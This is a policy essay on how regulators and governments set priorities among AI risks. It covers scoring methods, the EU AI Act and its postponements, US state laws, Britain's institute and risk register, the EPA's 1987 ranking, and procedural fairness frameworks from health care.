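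The Delphi researchers asked experts how dangerous each risk was, but not which measures would reduce it or what those measures would cost, so they did not measure tractability. They add that a catastrophic risk with no effective remedy may call for another approach, such as restricting the use of AI or suspending its development. How risks rank by tractability therefore depends on which measures a government is willing to consider. Loss of control may look almost impossible to reduce if the only option is more research, but much easier if the government is prepared to stop developers from training certain models.

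In weighted scoring, a regulator scores each risk on several criteria and adds up the scores. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists considerations that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses in selecting risks. The considerations include significant impact, high speed, cascading effects and difficulty of reversal. A regulator could turn these into scores, but would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

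Suppose the regulator scores the three risks from 1 to 5 on severity, likelihood and urgency. Fraud gets 2, 5 and 5, the supplier gets 3, 3 and 3, and the epidemic gets 5, 1 and 1. With equal weights, the averages are 4.0 for fraud, 3.0 for the supplier and 2.3 for the epidemic. If severity counts for 70% and the other two for 15% each, the epidemic scores 3.8, the supplier 3.0 and fraud 2.9. The order has reversed without any change in the evidence. The epidemic overtakes fraud once the weight on severity exceeds about 57%.

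The weights are the obvious value judgement, and a regulator can publish them. Other value judgements are harder to see. Adding the scores lets a high mark on one criterion offset a low mark on another, so an impossible disaster would still get points for severity. Converting harm into marks also shrinks the differences. The epidemic would do 5,000 times as much harm as the fraud, but its severity mark is only two and a half times as high. Finally, some criteria overlap. Fraud gains marks under "likelihood" because it is certain and under "urgency" because it is already happening, so the regulator counts much the same fact twice.

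Weighted scoring is the most flexible of the five rules because it can account for harms to rights, or for who bears a loss, without putting a price on them. But it is also the easiest to manipulate, because an official who has already decided which risk to rank first can usually find weights that produce that result.

### When a regulator can do without weights

A regulator can compare two risks without weighting the measures if one risk is worse on all of them. In the Delphi study, weapons and cyberattacks ranked above false information by mean severity, by chance of catastrophe in both scenarios, and as a top concern. Power centralisation ranked above competitive dynamics on all of these measures except mean severity, where it was behind by 0.02, too little to matter. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation were in the top five on all of these measures.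 A regulator that accepted the panel's judgement could reasonably treat these three as a leading group without ranking them against each other.

That group includes risks that people worried about extinction emphasise and one that people worried about exclusion emphasise, so it does not show which concern should come first. The method also does not help rank fraud against the epidemic, the pair in the invented example that divides people most. Fraud is far more likely but the epidemic is far worse, so neither leads on every measure.

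In such a case, the regulator can at least calculate how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision, as in the earlier comparison of extinction with existing harms. Here, its team would do equal good on either risk if the chance of the epidemic were 0.03% instead of 0.01%, and no panel of experts could reliably tell those two probabilities apart.

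## How governments have chosen so far

Few governments have published anything like a ranking of AI risks. Most have decided when laws take effect, which harms those laws cover and what agencies work on. These decisions put some risks ahead of others, often without anyone having to defend the order.

### The European Union's tiers

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI into tiers by the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few uses outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Companies may sell AI for "high-risk" uses only if they meet requirements for data quality, documentation, human oversight and reliability. According to the National Law Review, these uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI in products such as medical devices also counts as high-risk.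 For some other systems, the Act requires only disclosure, such as marking AI-generated images as artificial. Most AI falls into none of these tiers and faces hardly any new requirements.

General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, have separate rules. The European Parliament added references to these models in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. The strictest duties apply to models that may pose "systemic risk". Legislators initially defined these as models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

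The Act's tiers determine how strict the rules are, but not which risks officials work on first. A ban is the strictest rule, yet an agency could spend most of its time on high-risk systems because far more companies sell them. The Act also has gaps. It regulates software that helps employers decide whom to hire, but not the loss of jobs to AI, and it has few provisions on dependence on foreign suppliers.

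### The Code's four compulsory risks

The Act defines systemic risk broadly. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. Independent experts turned this definition into a working list of risks in a voluntary code of practice. The EU's AI Office published the code's final version on 10 July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025).

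Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Companies must also list other risks their model might pose. The Code gives examples, including discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. If a company considers discrimination and concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of it, the company can stop there, but it must assess the four compulsory risks in every case.

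The first draft of the Code of Practice, in November 2024, put large-scale discrimination on the main list of risks, but the third draft, in March 2025, made it optional. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in the drafting, complained that the experts had downgraded fundamental rights. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act itself gives harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of risk. The group blamed a narrow reading of the Act, in which a risk counts as systemic only if high-impact capabilities cause it.

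A joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks that developers had chosen to identify. It also warned that developers could refuse to share information about the other risks with European firms that build products on their models.

The narrow reading is defensible because the legal definition requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced abilities. An old model can discriminate when it screens job applications, but only a very capable one can give much help with a biological weapon. However, manipulation stayed on the compulsory list, even though swindlers also manipulate people with old models or with no model at all.

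Besides speed, knock-on effects and difficulty of reversal, the Code's criteria for identifying a systemic risk include whether the risk grows with a model's abilities or reach, and whether a few people could do disproportionate damage. Discrimination by a model that thousands of employers use would grow with the model's reach, and could be hard to reverse for someone who never gets a first job. The appendix that lists the four compulsory risks refers to these criteria but doesn't show how each candidate was assessed against them, so outsiders can't tell from it why manipulation was included but discrimination wasn't.

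The final Code partly addressed the critics' concerns. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers are expected to look for systemic risks beyond the four, including risks to fundamental rights. But the warning about outside assessors still applies in part, because developers decide which of those other risks their models pose.

Restoring discrimination to the main list would have affected few companies. The European Commission described the safety section as relevant only to a small number of developers of the most advanced models. The rules on high-risk uses matter much more to someone whose bank uses biased credit software, but the EU has postponed them.

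### Why the high-risk duties will start late

The Omnibus, which postponed the duties for hiring and credit software, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun. The table shows the order in which the main rules take effect.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| First set of bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
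| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators explain that the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were not ready on time. They feared that applying the rules on schedule would raise compliance costs too much, and held that the changes would not reduce the protection of health, safety and rights.

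The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the law, estimated that its changes could save €297 million to €433 million. It described them as "technical in nature" and concluded that there were no policy options for an impact assessment to compare meaningfully. The Commission received 513 responses to a call for evidence on its wider package of digital reforms, but it relied mainly on internal analysis for the proposal itself.

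The EU could instead have started with the duties that need no technical standard. Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses high-risk software to make or support decisions about people must tell them so. A bank can add this notice to a rejection letter before engineers agree on how to measure accuracy. The Omnibus postponed this duty with the rest, so a loan applicant may go another 16 months without knowing that software scored her. The Commission was still preparing guidance for companies on which systems count as high-risk. That is a good reason to delay the duty for borderline cases, but not for credit assessment, which the Act names explicitly.

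The European Commission also expected the amendments not to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because they left its scope and substantive requirements alone. But a requirement doesn't protect anyone until companies have to meet it. In the meantime, Europe's older laws on discrimination and data protection give the applicant some protection if she finds out what happened.

For some software, the delay could last much longer than 16 months. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them unless the design changes significantly. A credit-scoring product launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without meeting the duties. The original Act also had a grace period, but the postponement gives companies more time to launch products that qualify for it.

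The Commission first proposed a more flexible delay. According to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, the Commission could have started the rules early by deciding that adequate standards or guidance existed. Companies would then have had six months to comply for uses such as hiring, and a year for products. The final law instead sets fixed dates, which make planning easier, but the duties will not begin sooner if the standards are ready early.

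Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to penalise a developer that neglects the risk of cyberattacks from its most advanced model, while a lender whose software breaks the Act's credit-scoring requirements faces no penalty under them until December 2027. This schedule in effect ranks the risks, but it doesn't simply put future disasters ahead of existing harms, because the same law added the bans on sexual images. Legislators justified those bans by the spread of "nudification" apps, which they called an urgent problem and a form of violence, particularly against women.

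Which rules were ready explains the order better than any judgement about which harm is worse. The experts had finished the code for advanced models, and a ban can take effect without a detailed standard for every product. The Commission gave reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, but it treated the delay as technical and so avoided having to explain why biased credit software could wait longer than cyberattacks.

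### California's choice and Colorado's

In the United States, security fears have prompted one of the most significant federal actions on AI. The technology news site TechTarget reports that the Trump administration issued an executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models. The order followed reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. TechTarget suggests that security risks get attention first because they fit existing frameworks and somebody is already responsible for them. Responsibility for bias, job losses and concentrated power is rarely as clear.

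California chose to address catastrophic risk in SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The law applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

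SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. That is far lower than the million deaths in the Delphi study. But the incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. If credit software wrongly cost 100,000 people $10,000 each, their losses would total $1 billion, but the law would not apply because the software damaged no property and did none of these things.

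New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, also focuses on large developers and catastrophic harm. It gives those developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 focuses on the same companies and harms.

Colorado addressed discrimination first. Its SB 24-205, which the governor signed in May 2024, covered software that plays a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care and some other services. The law set no threshold for computing power. Developers and the organisations using the software would have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and people would be able to appeal adverse decisions.

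These duties were due to begin in February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators postponed them to 30 June 2026. That December, in an executive order against state regulation of AI, President Trump claimed that the law might force models to produce false results.

Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk rules would both place duties on a very large number of organisations, including banks, employers and insurers, and legislators postponed both before they took effect. SB 53, by contrast, affects a handful of developers, several of which had already published the kind of safety policies it requires. Two postponements are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that governments find it easier to regulate a few large companies than everyone who uses their products. If so, rules aimed at extinction and catastrophe have a political advantage unrelated to how likely those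 outcomes are.

A state with a narrow AI law may still address other risks through separate laws, as California does with deepfakes. To learn which risks a state puts first, one would have to compare its spending and enforcement on each risk rather than look only at its best-known AI law.

### Britain's changing priorities

British governments have changed their priorities several times, mostly without passing laws. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how parliamentary committees began with existing harms. In 2018, a House of Lords committee considered superintelligence and decided that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It prioritised biased algorithms, privacy and the market dominance of a few technology companies. In a 2022 policy paper, the government asked existing regulators to focus on high-risk concerns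 rather than "hypothetical or low risks".

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led the government to reconsider. In early 2023, it announced £100 million for a taskforce meant to give Britain its own AI capabilities and encourage the adoption of safe models. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and discussed existential risk. The government then turned the taskforce towards safety, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. Its job was to test advanced systems "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid progress in AI.

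Sunak's government moved people and money to severe risks within months, but it did not regulate the companies causing them. Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but it did not commit to a bill in its first parliamentary session. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing investment, particularly from America. In January 2025, the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, wrote that Britain would test AI "long before we regulate" it.

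A month later, the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Unlike most governments, it also named some of what it was leaving out, saying that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Observers disagree about whether the institute's remit became narrower. Ritchie and colleagues hold that its fundamental objectives did not change, and suggest that the government may have wanted to match the language of its American allies. They may be right about the staff's daily work, since the institute's mandate to avoid surprises never required staff to study bias. But the announcement made the staff much less likely to study it later.

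Britain's existing regulators are still responsible for bias, so the effect of the narrower remit depends on whether they can handle that work. In 2022, the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre, found that British regulators lacked AI expertise, coordinated poorly and were short of resources. The government announced more money for them in February 2024. The division of work is sensible if that money was enough, but otherwise people harmed by biased software have lost a possible source of expert help.

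In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill, which would go much further than the binding rules Labour had promised for the companies building the most powerful models. More than two years after the election, neither the comprehensive bill nor the narrower rules had become law.

### From Bletchley to Paris

The international summits' agenda widened after Bletchley. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, whose 29 signatories included the United States and China, drew particular attention to the cybersecurity and biotechnology risks of the most advanced systems. The declaration from the Seoul summit in May 2024, which China did not sign, put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety.

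The Seoul summit's most concrete result nevertheless concerned severe risks. Developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI promised to write safety frameworks that would keep the risks from their most advanced systems tolerable. These commitments were voluntary, but unlike the declaration's support for inclusivity, they gave companies a specific task, and anyone could later check whether a company had published a framework.

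France named its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. The closing statement covered access to AI, the future of work, environmental costs and avoiding market concentration. The last of these brought in the issue of corporate dominance, which Kurbalija had found missing from the Bletchley text. China signed this time, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the statement did too little on national security. India's summit a year later continued the move towards access.

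Each host government had a large part in setting its summit's agenda, and none published a comparison of the risks it included with those it left out. The changes between summits may therefore reflect what the British, South Korean, French and Indian governments wanted more than any new evidence about AI. For example, nothing presented at the Paris summit showed that biological weapons had become less dangerous since the Bletchley summit.

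In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. The 2026 edition has no separate sections on these topics, but it still covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, criminal use, unreliable systems, loss of control, and effects on jobs and human autonomy.

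The 2026 edition states openly that it covers only frontier risks, which is sensible for a report that has to keep up with a fast-moving field. But ministers who rely on it for a general picture of AI risk will read less about exclusion than they would have a year earlier, even though their own summits were spending more time on the subject.

### Delay, definition and remit

All these governments set priorities indirectly, using one or more of three methods.

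| Case | Put first | Left until later, or to others | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Discrimination, privacy, concentrated power | Definition |
| EU Omnibus | Advanced models, non-consensual sexual images | Hiring, credit, law enforcement | Delay |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophes involving advanced models | Discrimination, most fraud, lost jobs | Definition |
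| Colorado's SB 24-205 | Discrimination | Catastrophic risk; later, discrimination too | Definition, then delay |
| UK institute | Serious security risks | Bias, freedom of speech | Remit |

**Delay** is the easiest of the three to notice because the law states the new date. The postponed duty also remains law, so its supporters do not have to win the original argument again. But opponents gain time to weaken or repeal it, and a legislature that postpones a duty once has shown that it may do so again.

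Changing a **definition** can remove a risk from a law indefinitely. The Omnibus also changed the meaning of "safety component", which helps to decide whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Under the new definition, AI that only assists users, saves effort or improves performance does not fulfil a safety function, and the supplier determines the AI's purpose. The definition still covers components whose failure would endanger people, so a company cannot escape the rules just by calling a braking system a convenience. But for less obvious products, the outcome may depend on how the company describes them.

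The AI Act requires a company to register a system in an EU database if the company decides that the system is not high-risk, even though it is used in a high-risk area such as hiring. Outsiders need a record of such decisions to challenge them. The Commission proposed abolishing this duty, but legislators kept a simplified version because they considered registration crucial for supervision and "public accountability".

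**Remit** determines which risks an agency's staff are assigned to work on. A narrow remit leaves the other risks to other bodies, whether or not those bodies have the staff and powers to deal with them. Widening a remit can take people away from other work. The Commission estimated that its AI Office would need 53 full-time posts for its new tasks under the Omnibus, which include supervising many systems built on general-purpose models. It expected to fill 15 of them with existing staff, so others would need to take over their previous work.

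## What makes a ranking open to scrutiny

When the British government announced that its AI Security Institute would not focus on bias, it did not say how it had weighed bias against the risks the institute would still work on. The EU explained why its rules on hiring and credit software would start late, but not why biased credit software could wait longer than cyberattacks. People who lose out from such decisions have little reasoning to challenge. Health services have faced this problem for much longer, because a committee that pays for one new drug has less money for the next.

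Some countries first asked national commissions to write principles for rationing health care. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) explains that these principles proved too general to settle real cases. Reasonable people still disagree about how much extra priority the worst-off patients should get, and about whether small benefits to many can outweigh a large benefit to a few. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, therefore proposed rules for how to decide rather than what to decide, an approach they called "accountability for reasonableness".

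### Four conditions applied to AI

Daniels and Sabin (2008), in an update also titled *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions: publicity, relevance, revision and enforcement.

Publicity means that decision-makers publish their reasons as well as their decisions. An AI regulator would say which risks its staff work on and why it chose them. "We take a risk-based approach" would not be enough, because a regulator could say that about any ranking.

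Relevance requires a regulator to rely only on reasons that fair-minded people can accept as bearing on the decision, even if they would have decided differently. A rejected loan applicant might accept "nobody can yet test this software reliably" as a relevant reason for delay, while thinking it a poor one, but she would have no cause to accept "the lenders' association asked us to wait" as relevant.

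Revision means people can challenge a decision and the regulator reconsiders it when new evidence or arguments appear. An applicant whose complaint the regulator refuses to investigate needs an answer within weeks. A campaign group that thinks the whole ranking is wrong, perhaps because the regulator undercounted the victims of welfare software, needs a published reply to its evidence, but not the power to freeze the regulator's budget while it waits.

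Enforcement means making sure the other three conditions hold. A national auditor or a parliamentary committee has less reason than the regulator itself to overlook a missing explanation. Once a year, the auditor could check that the regulator had published its reasons, answered challenges and assigned staff as it said it would. The auditor could do this without judging whether fraud is worse than cyberattacks.

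Daniels and Sabin add that more general requirements of justice still apply, so a regulator could not use a fair procedure to justify ignoring complaints from one ethnic group. They report that health systems in Canada, Britain, New Zealand and Sweden explicitly apply the framework.

Accountability for reasonableness is easier to endorse than to apply. Officials running a programme to shorten waiting times in Ontario tried to base their decisions on scientific evidence, but did not state their reasons explicitly or apply them consistently. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities of a wait time management initiative* points out that, because they also left the public out, nobody could know whether the public would have found the same reasons relevant. The framework's wide adoption does not show that it leads to better priorities, or to priorities that people accept more readily.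 *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a plan for a study of the bodies that bought local health care in England, treats that as a question still to be tested.

The relevance condition has attracted the most criticism. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism and Intuitionism?*, argues that it allows almost any reason and doesn't help weigh one against another. His example is NICE, the body that decides which treatments England's health service must fund. NICE starts with the cost of each extra year of healthy life. If a treatment looks too expensive, the committee may still approve it because the disease is severe, the patients are near death or the treatment is innovative, among other reasons. These reasons have no set weights, so members rely on intuition, which Badano warns can conceal the influence of custom and vested interests.

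An AI regulator would have the same problem, because it could truthfully list severity, urgency and rights as its reasons and still put almost any risk first. *The ethical canary*, a 2024 paper on health priorities, adds that people also dispute what makes a procedure fair. The four conditions are therefore a minimum. A regulator that wants outsiders to be able to check its ranking also has to show how it weighed its reasons.

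### How the EPA ranked 31 problems

The US Environmental Protection Agency tried something similar in the 1980s. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 of its managers and specialists compared 31 environmental problems to examine whether the agency was spending too much on low-level exposure to toxic substances and too little on other dangers, including climate change.

The staff made four separate rankings, for cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and damage to things such as crops and buildings. Where data were missing, they used their own judgement. No problem ranked high on all four lists, or low on all four. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, ranked near the top for cancer but did little harm to ecosystems. Global warming ranked high for ecosystems but not for cancer. To merge the lists, the staff would have had to decide how many cases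 of cancer are as bad as a dead lake. They kept the lists separate, so readers could see which part of the result depended on evidence and which would depend on such a choice.

The rankings differed sharply from what the agency was doing. The GAO, which investigates federal spending for Congress, noted in an audit that hazardous waste sites received extensive public attention and federal money although the EPA group rated their risk as relatively low. Indoor air pollution and pesticides, which the group rated higher, received far less. Opinion polls helped explain the difference. The public was very worried about chemical waste but not very worried about indoor air or global warming, and the agency's programmes followed public concern more closely than the staff's estimates.

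The staff ranked the risk that remained under existing controls, so some problems may have ranked low because the agency was already spending heavily on them. The staff did not conclude that the public was wrong or that the money had been wasted. Similarly, if an AI regulator's enforcement has made fraud rarer, the low remaining risk is not a reason to disband the fraud team.

The staff had also deliberately left out whether people chose a risk and whether it was distributed fairly. Radon in a family's own house and waste that a company buries next door might cause the same number of cancers, but many people think the government owes them more protection from the waste. Someone could therefore rank the waste higher without misunderstanding the science.

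The EPA also could not move its money freely. The GAO explains that the agency got its powers from a dozen or so laws, each with its own standards, which left it little flexibility to set priorities across them. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, also blames public and political pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data. An AI regulator that publishes a ranking should therefore say which parts of its budget it is free to move, so that readers don't blame its judgement for priorities that parliament imposed.

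William Reilly, who became head of the EPA in 1989, asked the agency's outside scientific advisers, the Science Advisory Board, to review the exercise. The board set up a committee of 39 people from universities, state government, industry and public interest groups. *Reducing Risk* (1990), the committee's report, made ten recommendations, including that the EPA aim its work at the greatest opportunities for reducing risk, reflect those priorities in its budget, improve its data, and treat damage to ecosystems as seriously as damage to health. Aiming at the greatest opportunities means ranking risks by how tractable they are instead of how large they are.

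EPA Journal (1991), the agency's own magazine, opened a debate on whether Congress and the agency should use comparisons of risk to set priorities at all, and whether the science was good enough. Louisiana State University's law school, which keeps a copy of the 1987 ranking, says the ranking became a "cudgel" in the fight to require cost-benefit analysis for every environmental protection. Opponents of AI rules could likewise quote a risk's low place on a published ranking as proof that the risk needs no law.

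The EPA met Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition well and their revision condition fairly well, since outside scientists reviewed the result within four years. It did worse on relevance, because agency staff alone decided which features of a risk counted. It did worst on enforcement, because nothing required Congress or the agency to act on the ranking or explain why they didn't.

### What Britain's risk register shows and withholds

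The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), released in July, is the public version of an internal security assessment. The register is published regularly and compares 95 national risks, from floods to attacks on satellites.

The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score each risk. They describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score its likelihood and its impact from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and 5 means above 25%. The impact score covers human welfare, essential services, the economy and several other kinds of harm, and the most severe consequences determine it. A future pandemic, for example, scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies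 review the results.

These common scales are less uniform than they look, although the guide says they let readers compare different threats accurately. Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious acts over two, because malicious threats change faster. For example, a cyberattack with a 3% chance over two years scores 3. If the risk stays constant, the chance over five years is about 7.3%, which would score 4.

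AI has no score of its own on this matrix. The government treats it as a "chronic" risk, one that does its damage gradually, and assesses chronic risks with a different method. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks and discusses AI separately from the dominance of global technology companies. AI enters the main register indirectly, because officials responsible for each sudden risk must show how AI could make it worse. The guide mentions that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier.

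This is a reasonable way to handle a technology that makes many other dangers worse, but the scores don't show how much of the danger of a cyberattack comes from AI, or whether the government thinks AI matters more than flooding. The method also barely accounts for the risk of extinction. Officials who consider extinction highly unlikely would exclude it before scoring, and if they included it, it would receive the same 5 for impact as a severe pandemic.

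The guide says that the register does not publish or individually list "some highly sensitive areas". The technology ministry also has a more specialised AI risk register, which covers the full range of AI risks, including loss of control, according to a written answer to Parliament by the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Members of Parliament who want to know how Britain ranks AI risks against one another should ask for the ministry's register, with any sensitive passages removed.

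### Publishing weights and dissent

If a regulator publishes its criteria and weights before it scores any risk, its officials will find it much harder to choose an order first and then find weights to justify it. Publishing early also removes some of the cover that Badano worries about. If the regulator says that severity counts for half the score, a company that wants its product ranked lower has to argue about severity in public.

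Publication has drawbacks. Lobbyists will try to change the weights, and companies may shift harm into areas the criteria do not measure. Staff also have to spend some time writing explanations instead of investigating, though not much. If two people at a regulator of 100 spend three months on the document, they use half a per cent of its working time for the year.

The regulator should publish any disagreement along with its ranking. If a board votes five to four to put fraud above cyberattacks, readers need to know that one changed vote would have reversed the order. Some members may speak less freely if they know their objections will be published, but they could give their reasons anonymously, as experts do in a Delphi study.

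A computer simulation can show officials what their weights imply before they commit to them. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, tried this on three harms caused by AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested measures against each harm, such as having news publishers disclose their use of AI, and rated how much they wanted these measures. The 31 measures against political manipulation can form 2³¹, or just over two billion, different packages.

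A search program tried many packages, keeping and recombining the better ones. For each package, a language model rewrote three short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. A model adjusted to match the public's ratings then judged how much less severe and widespread the harm had become. In simplified form, the program scored each package as

score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

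The program chose only a few cheap and popular measures when the weights were equal, but many more, of more varied kinds, when harm reduction had the most weight. The evidence about each measure was the same in both cases.

The researchers stress that they measured how much harm people would perceive in a story, not how much harm a policy would prevent. They also estimated the costs themselves, with only moderate agreement. The program looks for measures against one harm at a time, so a regulator cannot use it to decide whether to address unemployment before manipulation. It is most useful for showing a minister who says that "cost and public opinion matter equally" which measures that weighting would lead to.

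### Naming the risks that wait

A list of priorities should name the risks it leaves out and the body responsible for each. A privacy authority, for example, may be formally responsible for a risk but have no staff who understand AI, so each entry should also give the number of staff and the legal powers available. If no body is responsible, the regulator should say so. This prevents two agencies from each assuming that the other is working on the problem.

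An agency that is assigned a risk in a regulator's published ranking may object that it never agreed to take it, which is a good reason for the regulator to ask before publishing. A more serious problem is that wrongdoers can read the ranking too. If a regulator announces that it will not pursue frauds below $500, swindlers can keep each fraud under that amount. The regulator can avoid this by naming broad kinds of risk but keeping the thresholds for individual cases private.

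### Interests and affected people

Experts who help rank risks, whether they come from companies, campaign groups or universities, should declare who pays them, what shares they own and which risk they have built a career on. Cremer and Kemp point out in *Democratising Risk* (2024) that wealthy technology donors fund much of the research on existential risk. For example, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to set up CSET, a research centre at Georgetown.

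A regulator that excluded everyone with such ties would lose many of the people who understand advanced models. It could instead let an engineer with shares in an AI company explain how a model works but not vote on how dangerous it is. Declarations help readers allow for bias, though they don't remove it. Readers can also use them to notice if every expert on a panel depends on the same donor.

People harmed by AI know things that specialists may miss, such as how long it takes to correct a false match. They need enough seats on a committee to be heard. Daniels discusses a Canadian study of committees that set priorities for new medical technologies, which found that the heart committee's single lay member was less effective than the cancer committee's three.

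Cremer and Kemp would go much further and have citizens judge which risks are worth taking. They mainly criticize the view that the future could contain vast numbers of technologically enhanced people and that losing that future would be the worst possible outcome. They think this view has dominated research on existential risk. By one influential definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years but made no major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find this strange. Experts who adopt the definition have settled a moral question before estimating any probability. Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to study how disasters happen separately from how bad they would be.

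Cremer and Kemp also fear that the response to a risk could do harm. Governments have often used frightening threats to justify emergency powers, and few threats are more frightening than extinction. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the disasters' severity and size. The powers may not have caused the deaths, since governments may use more of them when a disaster is going badly in ways the study did not measure. Even so, people who would live under mass surveillance are more likely than the officials who would run it to ask whether it is necessary.

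They also argue that diverse groups make more accurate judgements than small groups of experts. They rely partly on mathematical models in which people with different ways of thinking solve a problem together, and everyone can recognise a better answer once somebody finds it. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of extinction in that way, so this argument gives little reason to trust a citizens' panel over specialists on whether the chance is 0.1% or 0.001%.

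Citizens have a much better claim to decide how many wrongful arrests matter as much as a death, or whether losses to the poorest should count extra. Expertise in computing doesn't answer those questions, so a regulator could let a panel of residents, chosen by lot, recommend how much weight to give each kind of harm while specialists estimate probabilities and effects. The regulator could then publish the recommended weights and the estimates separately.

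A citizens' panel takes months, and its members need money for travel, childcare and lost work. It also leaves out foreigners and people not yet born. Cremer and Kemp want policies to wait for approval from ordinary citizens as well. Waiting for approval suits a permanent law better than an order to disconnect a dangerous model immediately.

### Testing the order

Before publishing a ranking, a regulator should check whether the ranking changes under different assumptions. Suppose it estimates how much harm a team of ten could prevent in two years by working on each of four risks. In this invented example, the estimate for attacks by AI agents is 100 units of harm, 70 of which come from preventing rare disasters, such as a long national power cut. The estimate for a foreign supplier's withdrawal comes entirely from a rare event.

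| Harm one team could prevent | Best estimate | Rare disasters ten times less likely | Rare disasters ten times more likely | Losses to the poorest count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning fraud | 120 | 120 | 120 | 150 |
| Attacks by AI agents | 100 | 37 | 730 | 110 |
| Unfair automated decisions | 90 | 90 | 90 | 162 |
| Foreign supplier withdraws its AI | 30 | 3 | 300 | 36 |

Three risks come first in at least one column, so the regulator would mislead people if it published the first column as a firm order. Fraud ranks above attacks by AI agents only if rare disasters are less than about 29% more likely than the best estimate, and no estimate of a rare disaster is that precise. Fraud and agent attacks are in the top three whichever assumption the regulator uses. The supplier risk is last unless rare disasters are far more likely than the regulator thinks. The regulator could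 reasonably publish fraud and agent attacks as a leading pair, without ranking one above the other.

The test takes an analyst a few days. The analyst chooses which assumptions to vary and can choose ones that don't affect the ranking, so an outside reviewer should pick at least some of them. Every column in the table also assumes that the team would know how to prevent the harm, so readers cannot use the table to check that assumption.

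### Review dates and triggers

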